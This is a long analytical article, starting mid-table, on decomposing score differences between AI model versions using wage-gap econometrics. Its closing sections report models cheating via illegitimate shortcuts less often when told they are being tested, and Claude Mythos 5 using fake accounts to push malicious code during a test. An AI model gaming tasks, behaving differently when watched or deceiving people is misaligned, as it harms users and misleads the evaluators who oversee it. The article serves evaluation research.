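| What would the new prompts have done to the score without a release? | Old version on both mixes | −10.0 |
| How much harder are the new prompts for the version now in service? | New version on both mixes | −7.4 |
| Which version suits a customer who will send 10% simple questions, 20% coding and 70% long tasks? | Both versions on the customer's mix | +12.3 for the new version |

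The first two questions are both about an upgrade under current traffic, which means traffic before the release in one and after it in the other. Going back to the old version would lower the score by 9.0 points only if users kept sending the new mix. Some would probably stop sending long tasks if they had started because the new version could handle them. The third answer has a similar condition, since the mix might not have changed so much without the release.

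The +12.3 in the last row is the difference between the new version's 63.3% success rate on the customer's mix and the old version's 51.0%. That mix isn't an average of the old and new mixes, and no choice of reference would have produced this figure. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* does the same thing on a larger scale by building tests for particular uses. Of the 15 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 did best on the test for an English legal chatbot, but it came second to the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct on a general test balanced by subject.

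A company that follows many versions over several years can also compare them all on one fixed mix. Statistical agencies do something like this when they measure monthly inflation with a basket from an earlier year, a practice the IMF chapter describes as typical. On a fixed mix, the improvements from the first version to the second and from the second to the third add up to the improvement from the first to the third. They generally don't if each comparison uses the traffic of its own period. But a fixed mix goes out of date, and a kind of prompt that nobody sent in the chosen year has no weight in it, however common it later becomes.

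## Assigning the difference to particular kinds of prompt

After finding that the new version gained 6.4 points on the old mix, an evaluator will usually want to know which kinds of prompt the gain came from. Decomposition software prints a separate line for each category in the regression, but these lines don't reliably show this because their values depend on which category the analyst left out as the baseline.

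In the three-category example, the new version's success rate rose by 2 points on simple questions, 8 on coding and 15 on long tasks. With the new version as the reference, the regression can split the +6.4 in three ways.

| Baseline | Intercept | Simple questions | Coding | Long tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | +2.0 | none | +1.8 | +2.6 | +6.4 |
| Coding | +8.0 | −3.0 | none | +1.4 | +6.4 |
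| Long tasks | +15.0 | −6.5 | −2.1 | none | +6.4 |

The intercept column gives the improvement on the baseline category. Every other entry is a category's share of the old prompts multiplied by how much more that category improved than the baseline. Coding improved by 6 points more than simple questions, the baseline in the first row, so its entry there is 0.3 × 6 = +1.8. It improved by 7 points less than long tasks, the baseline in the last row, so its entry there is 0.3 × (−7) = −2.1. Someone who saw only the last row might think the new version had got worse at coding, although its success rate on coding rose from 70% to 78%.

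The sum of the entries for all the categories also depends on the baseline. It is +4.4, −1.6 or −8.6, and the rest of the 6.4 points goes into the intercept.

Economists have known about this for decades. Fortin and colleagues quote a 1983 paper by F. L. Jones that called such a breakdown "arbitrary and uninterpretable" in most applications. In Fortin and colleagues' wage data, differences in how industries pay men and women contribute −0.092 to the gap in log wages if the baseline is a group of industries that includes construction and transport, but +0.014 if it is education, health and public administration.

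The baseline can also affect statistical significance. In the German data of Giesecke and Jann, education contributes 0.092 to the unexplained part when the baseline is the lowest level of schooling, and 0.031 when it is mid-level vocational qualifications. Only the smaller figure is significant at the 5% level.

Even when a feature has only two categories, its contribution to the unexplained part depends on which category is the baseline. Yun (2003) argues this in *A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, though Fortin and colleagues suggest that the problem doesn't occur with two categories. Suppose half the prompts are in English, and a new version gains 2 points on those and 10 points on the rest. Language then contributes +4 points to the unexplained part if English is the baseline, and −4 if the other languages are.

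### Fewer simple questions or more long tasks?

The explained part has a milder form of the problem. With the new version as the reference, this part is −7.4 points, because 20% of traffic moved from simple questions, where that version scores 92%, to long tasks, where it scores 55%. The regression assigns all −7.4 points to the growth in long tasks if simple questions are the baseline, and to the decline in simple questions if long tasks are the baseline. With coding as the baseline, it assigns −2.8 points to simple questions and −4.6 to long tasks.

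All three describe the same shift in traffic, and the total across categories is always −7.4. An evaluator can therefore say how much the kind of prompt contributed to the explained part and compare that with the contribution of length, but can't divide the −7.4 among the kinds of prompt without making a further choice.

The figure for a single category can depend heavily on which category is the baseline. In the wage data, 23.7% of men and 12.0% of women worked in manufacturing. Fortin and colleagues show that the estimated contribution of this gap is almost three times as large when the baseline is education and health as when it is construction and transport. The total contribution of all industries is 0.017 with either baseline.

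### Averaging over the baselines

Yun's remedy is to use every category as the baseline in turn and average the results. The analyst needs to run only one regression per version, because subtracting the average coefficient from each coefficient, and adding it to the intercept, has the same effect. In the three-category example, the intercept becomes the simple average of the three improvements, (2 + 8 + 15) / 3 = 8.33. Each category then contributes its share times its deviation from that average:

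- simple questions: 0.5 × (2 − 8.33) = −3.17
- coding: 0.3 × (8 − 8.33) = −0.10
- long tasks: 0.2 × (15 − 8.33) = +1.33

These contributions and the intercept add up to 6.4, and they don't depend on a baseline. But simple questions and coding have negative contributions even though the new version improved on both, because a negative contribution means only that the category improved by less than 8.33 points.

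The 8.33 average also depends on how the prompts are divided into categories, because it gives the three categories equal weight whatever their share of traffic. If the company split simple questions into factual questions and small talk, with the same improvement of 2 points on each, the average would fall to 6.75 and coding's contribution would change from −0.10 to +0.38, even though nothing about the coding prompts had changed.

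Weighting the average by each category's share of prompts avoids that. If the weights are the average of the old and new shares, the intercept is 7.7 and coding contributes +0.09, however finely the company divides simple questions. Giesecke and Jann think the weighted average is probably better, partly because it limits the influence of rare categories. Yun prefers the simple average. If the weights are each group's own shares, the categories' explained and unexplained contributions always cancel, which Yun considers undesirable.

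Fortin and colleagues are sceptical of all such adjustments because they think the results may lack a simple meaning and be hard to compare across studies. They prefer to choose a meaningful baseline and keep it. A fixed baseline is reasonable for testing whether long tasks improved more than simple questions, but it doesn't show where the 6.4 points came from.

### Contributions without a baseline

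The simplest answer is to multiply each category's improvement by its share of the prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Share, old | Improvement | Contribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 50% | +2 | +1.0 | −1.0 to +3.0 |
| Coding | 30% | +8 | +2.4 | +0.3 to +4.5 |
| Long tasks | 20% | +15 | +3.0 | +1.3 to +4.7 |
| Total | 100% | | +6.4 | |

There is no baseline or intercept, and a category's contribution is positive exactly when the new version does better on it. Splitting the simple-questions category in two wouldn't change coding's contribution. The intervals assume 1,000 graded prompts from each period and treat the old shares as fixed. They show that long tasks and coding both contributed, but 1,000 prompts are too few to tell which contributed more. With 50 categories instead of three, two or three would probably look significant by chance.

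Showing each category's improvement next to its contribution helps, because a category can contribute a lot just by being common. Fortin and colleagues calculate similar contributions for the unexplained wage gap. The gap was widest in the construction and transport group, at 0.128, but that group accounted for only 31% of the total. "Other services" accounted for 58% with a gap of 0.048, because many more women worked there.

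If the regression includes other features, the analyst can predict both versions' results for every prompt, take the differences, and add them up by category. These totals also don't depend on the choice of baseline.

The same approach works badly for the mix part. Multiplying each change in share by the new version's success rate gives −0.20 × 92 = −18.4 for simple questions and +0.20 × 55 = +11.0 for long tasks, which wrongly makes it look as if the extra long tasks raised the score. They added successes, but only by replacing other prompts.

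A better method subtracts an average from each success rate before multiplying by the change in share. If the average is the 80.4% that the new version would have scored on the old mix, simple questions contribute −2.3 points and long tasks −5.1. These figures still depend on the average chosen, and using 73% would give −3.8 and −3.6. When only two categories change, it is clearer to report that 20% of traffic moved from simple questions to long tasks, where the success rate is 37 points lower.

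### Where a numeric feature starts

Numeric features have no baseline category, but their zero point causes the same problem. The earlier example used the lines 90 − 4 × length and 91 − 3 × length, and its new prompts averaged 600 words. The intercept contributed 1 of the 7 points due to the model, and length contributed the other 6.

Measuring length from a different starting point changes that split.

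| Length counted from | Change in intercept | Contribution of length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 words | +1 | +6 | +7 |
| 400 words | +5 | +2 | +7 |
| 600 words | +7 | 0 | +7 |
| 1,000 words | +11 | −4 | +7 |

The intercept is the improvement on a prompt at the zero point, and the lines are further apart for longer prompts. The explained part stays at −8 points because moving the zero point changes both average lengths by the same amount.

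No user sends an empty prompt, so zero words is not a natural starting point for measuring prompt length. Many features, such as a difficulty rating from 1 to 10, have no natural zero. Giesecke and Jann found that years of education contributed 0.052 to the unexplained wage gap when they counted from zero, and 0.0005 when they counted from the average of 12.8 years.

As Yun notes, an evaluator can't average over the possible zero points, because there are infinitely many. The evaluator can instead report the improvement at several lengths that both versions handled, such as +2 points at 100 words, +5 at 400 and +7 at 600. Another option is to divide length into bands and treat each band as a category.

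### Several features at once

In the earlier regression with both features, the explained part was −8.4 points for the kind of prompt and −4.6 for length. But long tasks have longer prompts, so some of the increase in length happened only because users sent more long tasks. It isn't obvious whether to assign the effect of that increase to length or to the kind of prompt.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) resolves this with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. It studies a fixed model whose performance differs between two settings. The method attributes the difference to changes in each variable's distribution given its causes, including the outcome's. It switches these distributions from the first setting to the second in every possible order and averages the effect of each switch over those orders. This average is again the Shapley value.

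Suppose the kind of prompt influences its length, and not the other way round. With the old version as the reference, changing the kinds first lowers the score from 74% to 64%, and then changing the lengths within each kind lowers it to 61%. In the opposite order, changing the lengths lowers it to 72.2%, and then changing the kinds lowers it to 61%. Averaging over the two orders gives −10.6 points for the kind of prompt and −2.4 for length. The total of −13.0 matches the regression's, but the figure for the kind of prompt now includes the effect of the extra length that comes with long tasks.

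The analyst can't tell from the records which way the influence runs, and so has to supply the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two opposite graphs produce the same change in performance but require opposite attributions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They removed some older patients from the Midwestern hospital data to create a known shift, trained the model on the remaining data, and applied it to hospitals in the South. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Training a new model with more data on older Midwestern patients reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. This result is good evidence that the attribution was useful, though the researchers had created the shift.

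### Prompts that nobody sent

Comparing two versions of a model means switching the model as well as the features of the prompt mix. Treating the model as another feature would be a mistake, because some orders would switch it when only part of the mix had changed, and its contribution would then depend on results for mixes that never existed.

Hyunwook Koh's method in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* avoids this by using the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The first stage splits the score difference into a model part and a mix part, treating the mix as a whole, which amounts to averaging the two references. The second stage divides the mix part among the features. The method does not divide the model part, so an evaluator who wants to know where the model improved still needs the contributions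 by category.

The second stage has to estimate scores for partly switched prompts, which have some features from the new mix and others from the old. In this constructed example, the model didn't change.

| Kind of prompt | Share, old | Share, new | Success rate, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, not coding | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| English, coding | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| Other language, not coding | 10% | 10% | 90% |
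| Other language, coding | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The score falls from 86% to 74%. The share of coding prompts is 50% in both periods, while the share in other languages rises from 20% to 50%. To find the effect of language alone, the analyst needs a mix with the new share of other languages and the old share of coding prompts. Half the prompts in that mix are in other languages and half are coding prompts, but the data don't show how many are both. The overlap could be anywhere from none to 50% of the prompts, and the score anywhere from 90% to 70%.

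If we assume the two features combine at random, 25% of the prompts have both. The Shapley calculation then gives −9 points to language and −3 to coding, although the amount of coding never changed. Koh instead pairs old and new prompts so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. In this example, 30% of prompts change from English to another language and no prompt changes in any other way, so language gets all −12 points and coding gets none.

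That seems more sensible, but it is still an assumption because no user sent the partly switched prompts. A third approach, which Koh attributes to a 2015 paper by Rothe, reports the change in how features go together as a separate item. Here, the rise in other languages would account for −6 points and their closer association with coding for the other −6. If features don't interact, so that their effects simply add up, every pairing gives the same contributions. With a linear regression, the method then reduces to an ordinary Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition with the average of the two versions as the reference.

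Twenty yes-or-no switches have over a million possible combinations, so Koh's software can use a random sample of orders. In simulations, flexible models estimated the contributions much more accurately than linear regression when features interacted or had curved effects, but less accurately when the true relationship was linear.

Koh's main example compares the body mass index of 730 British and 1,864 American men, using 53 kinds of gut bacteria as features. The British average was 0.53 lower, and differences in the bacteria accounted for 0.10 of that. The two largest individual contributions were +0.076 and −0.065, which nearly cancel. The method doesn't yet provide confidence intervals, so it is hard to judge how reliable these figures are. A decomposition with many prompt features could easily produce large contributions with opposite signs too.

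### Explaining the pattern instead of the average

A feature can strongly affect performance without changing the average if it raises performance on some prompts and lowers it on others. Singh, Xia and colleagues account for this in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, a 2024 conference paper. They first divide the change in a model's performance into parts due to background features such as age, to the remaining features, and to the outcome. For each of the last two parts, they then measure how well a change involving only certain features reproduces the pattern of gains and losses across subgroups. Each feature's score is the share of variation explained, not points of the difference, so it can't be added to the figures in the tables above.

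One experiment used a model trained on general patients at a San Francisco hospital to predict who would return within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on those patients but 53% on patients with heart failure, mostly because the two groups had different characteristics. The averages of nearly every feature differed significantly between the groups, so comparing them gave little indication of the cause. The method singled out two of the 16 diagnoses: drug-related or toxic conditions, and mental health or substance use disorders in remission. This made sense to the hospital's clinicians, since over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. There were too few data to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

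The method doesn't need a known causal graph, but it must assume a form for each partial change, and it requires overlap. The paper suggests converting text into a few measured features first.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) concede in a follow-up, *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, that the earlier method needs unrealistically large datasets. They replace its scores with yes-or-no tests. Before testing, the analyst chooses the smallest subgroup size that matters and the largest acceptable decline. The first test checks for any subgroup of at least that size with a larger decline, and the second checks whether a change in one or a few features could account for the decline.

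An evaluator could use the first test to check whether a new version with a better average has become much worse on some kind of prompt. The results of the second test need more care because it keeps a feature as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. A small sample may therefore leave many features on the list.

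## What the unexplained part can and cannot be taken to show

In the three-category example, the unexplained part is +9.0 points with the old version as the reference. This equals the effect of changing the model only under certain conditions, which Fortin and colleagues set out for wages. Apart from overlap, an evaluator has to be able to assume three things:

- Prompts with the same measured features are equally hard in both periods. (Economists call this condition ignorability.)
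- A version's success rate on a given kind of prompt doesn't change when the prompt mix does.
- "The old version on the new prompts" has a definite meaning.

Success rates can depend on the mix if prompts compete for shared resources. Suppose that having twice as many long tasks slows the company's servers, so more simple questions time out too. The old version would then have fallen short of its 90% success rate on simple questions, so the true counterfactual mean would be below 64% and the model would have improved by more than 9.0 points. Fortin and colleagues give a similar warning about recessions. Pay rates from 2005 probably still applied to workers in 2007, but the 2007 rates may not have applied in 2009. The mix shouldn't affect success rates on a test that runs each item separately with a generous time limit.

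"The old version" could mean the old model as it ran at the time, with the system prompt, tools and grader of that period, or the old model inside today's product. The 64% comes from old records, so it describes the first.

### The dispute over wage discrimination

Even if the data recorded every relevant difference between men and women, an unexplained wage gap might not measure discrimination. According to IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination*, the regression may have the wrong functional form, or the women in the data may be an unusual group. If women expect discrimination and only the most able take jobs, the unexplained part will understate the discrimination that women in general face.

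A small unexplained gap does not prove that pay is fair either. In IZA World of Labor's American example, the average unexplained gap is close to zero, but women near the bottom of the pay scale earn more than men with the same characteristics, and women near the top earn much less.

A company can switch between model versions whenever it likes, so the objection that nobody can change a worker's sex or race doesn't carry over to them. The objections about unrecorded differences and unusual samples still apply, and both are serious for production logs.

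### Hidden difficulty

Suppose some coding prompts ask the model to fix a bug in a large, unfamiliar program, and the company labels these simply as "coding". These prompts made up 20% of coding prompts before the release and 50% afterwards. The old version succeeds on 46% of them and on 76% of other coding prompts.

| Coding prompts | Share, old | Share, new | Success rate, old version |
|---|---|---|---|
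| Large programs | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| Other | 80% | 50% | 76% |
| Old version's average | 70% | 61% | |

The old version's success rate on coding falls by 9 points, from 70% to 61%, with no change in the model. The company recorded only the 70%, so its counterfactual mean of 64% is too high. Coding makes up 30% of the new prompts, so the correct mean is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 points lower, or 61.3%. The mix therefore accounts for −12.7 points instead of −10.0, and the model for +11.7 instead of +9.0.

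The same thing happened in Cai and colleagues' census example. The missing feature was education, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it than people in West Virginia.

An evaluator can't rule out hidden differences, but can calculate how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. The error they cause is

share of prompts affected × change in the share of hard prompts × gap in success rates

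Hidden changes could cancel the +9.0 only if they made the new prompts 9 points easier for the old version. If they affected every kind of prompt equally, the share of hard prompts would have to fall by the following amounts.

| Gap between hard and other prompts | Fall that cancels the +9.0 | Fall that makes it statistically insignificant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 45 percentage points | 24 percentage points |
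| 30 points | 30 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
| 50 points | 18 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

The last column uses the standard error of 2.1 from the earlier calculation, which puts the lower end of the 95% interval at +4.9. If the hidden change affected only coding prompts, all of them would have to be hard before the release and none afterwards for a 30-point gap to cancel the +9.0.

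The measured shift from simple questions to long tasks lowered the score by 10.0 points. To cancel the model's improvement, unmeasured features would need to have made the prompts easier by almost as much as the measured ones made them harder. That seems unlikely, since users who send more long tasks are probably not also sending easier prompts of each kind. Unmeasured features could much more easily account for a small unexplained part. If it were −2 points, and the model scored 30 points lower on hard prompts than on easy ones, a rise of less than 7 percentage points in the share of hard prompts would be enough.

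The evaluator can also look for the most plausible hidden feature directly. By reading 200 coding prompts from each period, shuffled together, the evaluator could estimate the change from 20% to 50% with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. If the change is real, the feature belongs in the decomposition.

### When users choose the version

Hidden differences are especially likely if users choose between the two versions. In this hypothetical example, the new version is 5 points better on both routine and difficult coding problems, but users send it more of the difficult ones.

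| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, routine problems | 80% | 85% |
| Success rate, difficult problems | 50% | 55% |
| Share of difficult problems | 20% | 50% |
| Success rate, all coding | 74% | 70% |

If the company records only that these are coding problems, the whole difference of −4 points goes into the unexplained part, so the better version looks worse. Fortin and colleagues describe a similar problem with union membership. Workers can have some choice about joining, and those who join may differ from the rest in ways the survey did not measure.

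Retries make the problem worse. If people try the cheaper old version first and send only its failures to the new one, the new version receives those prompts because they are hard. Counting each task once, under the version that received it first, removes those cases.

When the new version replaces the old one for everyone, users can't choose between versions, but they still decide what to send. Before the release, they may have held back long tasks that they expected to fail. The old version's 40% success rate on long tasks would then cover only those that users thought it could manage, just as the women in a wage survey may be those who expected to do well. The old version would have succeeded less often on the long tasks that arrived later, so the +9.0 would understate the improvement.

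This bias probably grows over time. The developers in the Cursor study took four to six weeks to move on to more complex tasks, so prompts from the first two weeks after a release should resemble the old ones more closely than later prompts. If the unexplained part shrinks over the following months while the model stays the same, a likely reason is that the prompts within each category have become harder.

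Random assignment would solve the problem. If the company doesn't want to force a version on anyone, it can randomize each user's default version and let them switch. Economists call a random default like this an instrumental variable. Fortin and colleagues note that it gives a valid decomposition only for "compliers", here the people who use whichever version is their default. The result wouldn't cover enthusiasts who always pick the newest model, and their prompts may well be the hardest.

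### Changes to the grader and the software

The unexplained part also includes the effect of anything else that changed along with the model. Suppose the company switched at the release to a stricter grader that passes 4 percentage points fewer answers of the same quality. With the old grader, the new version would have scored 77% instead of 73%, and the unexplained part would have been +13.0 points.

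*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much graders and each other source of variation contributed to the uncertainty in an average score. The score came from three language models judging 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
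| Differences between items in the same category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions, on average | under 0.5% |

The 43.8% figure is a share of variance, which measures how widely results would spread if an evaluator repeated the measurement with other judges. It doesn't mean that 43.8% of a change in a safety score comes from the grader. It also doesn't measure bias, which is an error in one direction, so it doesn't show how many points a particular change of judge would add or remove, or which judge is right.

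If one judge grades both versions, its general strictness affects both scores and cancels out of the difference. A preference for one version's style doesn't cancel, and Messing notes that the study's framework doesn't capture such preferences. If the judge changes between versions, the difference in strictness biases the comparison. Grading more answers doesn't reduce this bias and only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. In Messing's simulation, language models scored pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The 95% intervals based on one judge and one set of instructions contained the average over all the judges and instructions reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

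Averaging over several judges makes a score more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. If three judges all reward long answers, their scores will be similar but still wrong. Messing treats accuracy as a separate question, which requires checking the scores against human labels or known answers.

Small changes to instructions can have large effects too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it. Scoring the unfinished responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%.

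For agents, the harness can change the gap between two models. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks by 17 models in six harnesses. Some models suited some harnesses better than others, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. By that estimate, the gap between two models in a single harness would typically differ by about 5 points (3.5 × √2) from their average gap over many harnesses. Successive versions of one model may be more alike in this way, but a company that updates its harness along with its model can't assume so.

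### Changing one component at a time

An evaluator can separate these effects by changing one component at a time and keeping the prompts the same. Suppose the company introduced a new grader, new tools and a new system prompt along with the new model. It might get the following scores on the new prompts.

| Grader | Model | Tools | System prompt | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | Old | 64% | |
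| New | Old | Old | Old | 61% | −3 |
| New | New | Old | Old | 68% | +7 |
| New | New | New | Old | 70% | +2 |
| New | New | New | New | 73% | +3 |

The changes add up to the +9.0 in the unexplained part, but the model contributes +7. Without the grader, which isn't part of what users receive, the product improved by 12 points, from 61% to 73%.

The evaluator can still use part of this design after the company has retired the old model. The first two rows need only the old model's stored answers, which the evaluator grades twice and then adjusts to the new prompt mix as before. The other rows use the new model, but they require that the company kept the old system prompt and tools and that the new model can run with them.

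The figures depend on the order of the changes, for the same reason that the two references give different results. If the old model couldn't have used the new tools, the tools would appear to contribute nothing if they were introduced before the new model. Testing all combinations of four components takes 16 scores, so it is more practical to reverse the order of the two components most likely to interact. The sampling settings, time limits and test software should stay the same throughout.

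Each score also needs repeated runs. Messing cites Yuan and colleagues' finding that randomness in the computing infrastructure can give accuracy a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, even at temperature zero. With that much variation, a step of +2 or +3 from single runs could not be distinguished from noise.

### Items in the training data

Even if the evaluator keeps every component and item the same, an item may measure something different in the new version. If the new version was trained on that item, it may be recalling the answer instead of working it out.

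In the earlier test of 1,000 items, the score rose from 74% to 78%. Suppose that 200 of the items had leaked, and that this raised the new version's success rate on them by 20 points. The leak would account for the entire 4-point rise, yet the explained part would still be zero, and the paired standard error of 1.2 points would not indicate the leak. The gain on this test would be real, but it wouldn't carry over to other questions.

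A good check is to write new items of the same kinds and run both versions of the model on them. If the new version gains 4 points on the published items and nothing on the new ones, a leak is the likely explanation. This takes many new items. With 1,000 published and 1,000 new items, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a 4-point effect from a leak would be only just detectable.

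Training on similar prompts can have a comparable effect without any leaked answers. Messing cites a 2025 analysis of Chatbot Arena by Singh and colleagues (not the group that developed the subgroup tests above), which found that access to Arena data improved performance on Arena-style prompts by up to 112%, with no corresponding gain on outside benchmarks. Some of that gain may be real improvement for a company whose users resemble Arena's, but for anyone else it overstates what the new version can do.

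The same analysis found that Meta's Llama 4 had 27 private variants on the site before its launch, and that only the best score was published. Luck tends to inflate a score chosen this way. If 27 candidates were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 1.2 points, the highest would be about 2.4 points above the true value on average. Retesting the winner on new items removes this inflation.

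### Models that recognize a test

A version may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open-weight models. Given one prompt of each kind, it picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. The models' internal activity therefore contains some information about whether a prompt is a test, but this alone doesn't show that the information affects their answers.

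If recognizing that they are being tested shifts both versions' scores equally, the effect cancels out of the comparison. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which it did not cancel. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable faced a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, and some runs began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

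| Runs that took the shortcut | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 57% | 34% | −23 |
| With the extra line | 53% | 7% | −46 |

One sentence doubles the apparent improvement, though this result comes from a single task and peralice calls it very tentative. A wider comparison suggests the same thing. On a set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders to a similar extent. If so, much of the 20-point difference reflects how easy the traps are to recognize.

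Other evidence makes it hard to predict the direction of the effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior and that adding awareness reduced it, so tests would make models look safer than they are. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. A new model version could therefore score higher just because it is better at guessing what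 an evaluation is for.

An evaluator also cannot assume that awareness rises steadily and subtract a trend. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found less unprompted awareness in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Awareness has risen more recently. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic judged that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Evaluators would need such an estimate to correct the scores for awareness.

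Looking in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is only a partial check, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The check may also become less reliable, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

During a test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they recognized they were being tested. A decomposition can't settle this, since both effects would fall in the unexplained part.

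Evaluators can run each version with and without a statement that it is being tested, as peralice did, to see whether the difference between versions depends on that statement. If production data are available, a better check is to measure the gap between test and production scores for each version in comparable situations. If both versions do 5 points better in production than on the test, the difference between them is the same in production. If the old version does 5 points better and the new one 15, the test understates the improvement by 10 points.
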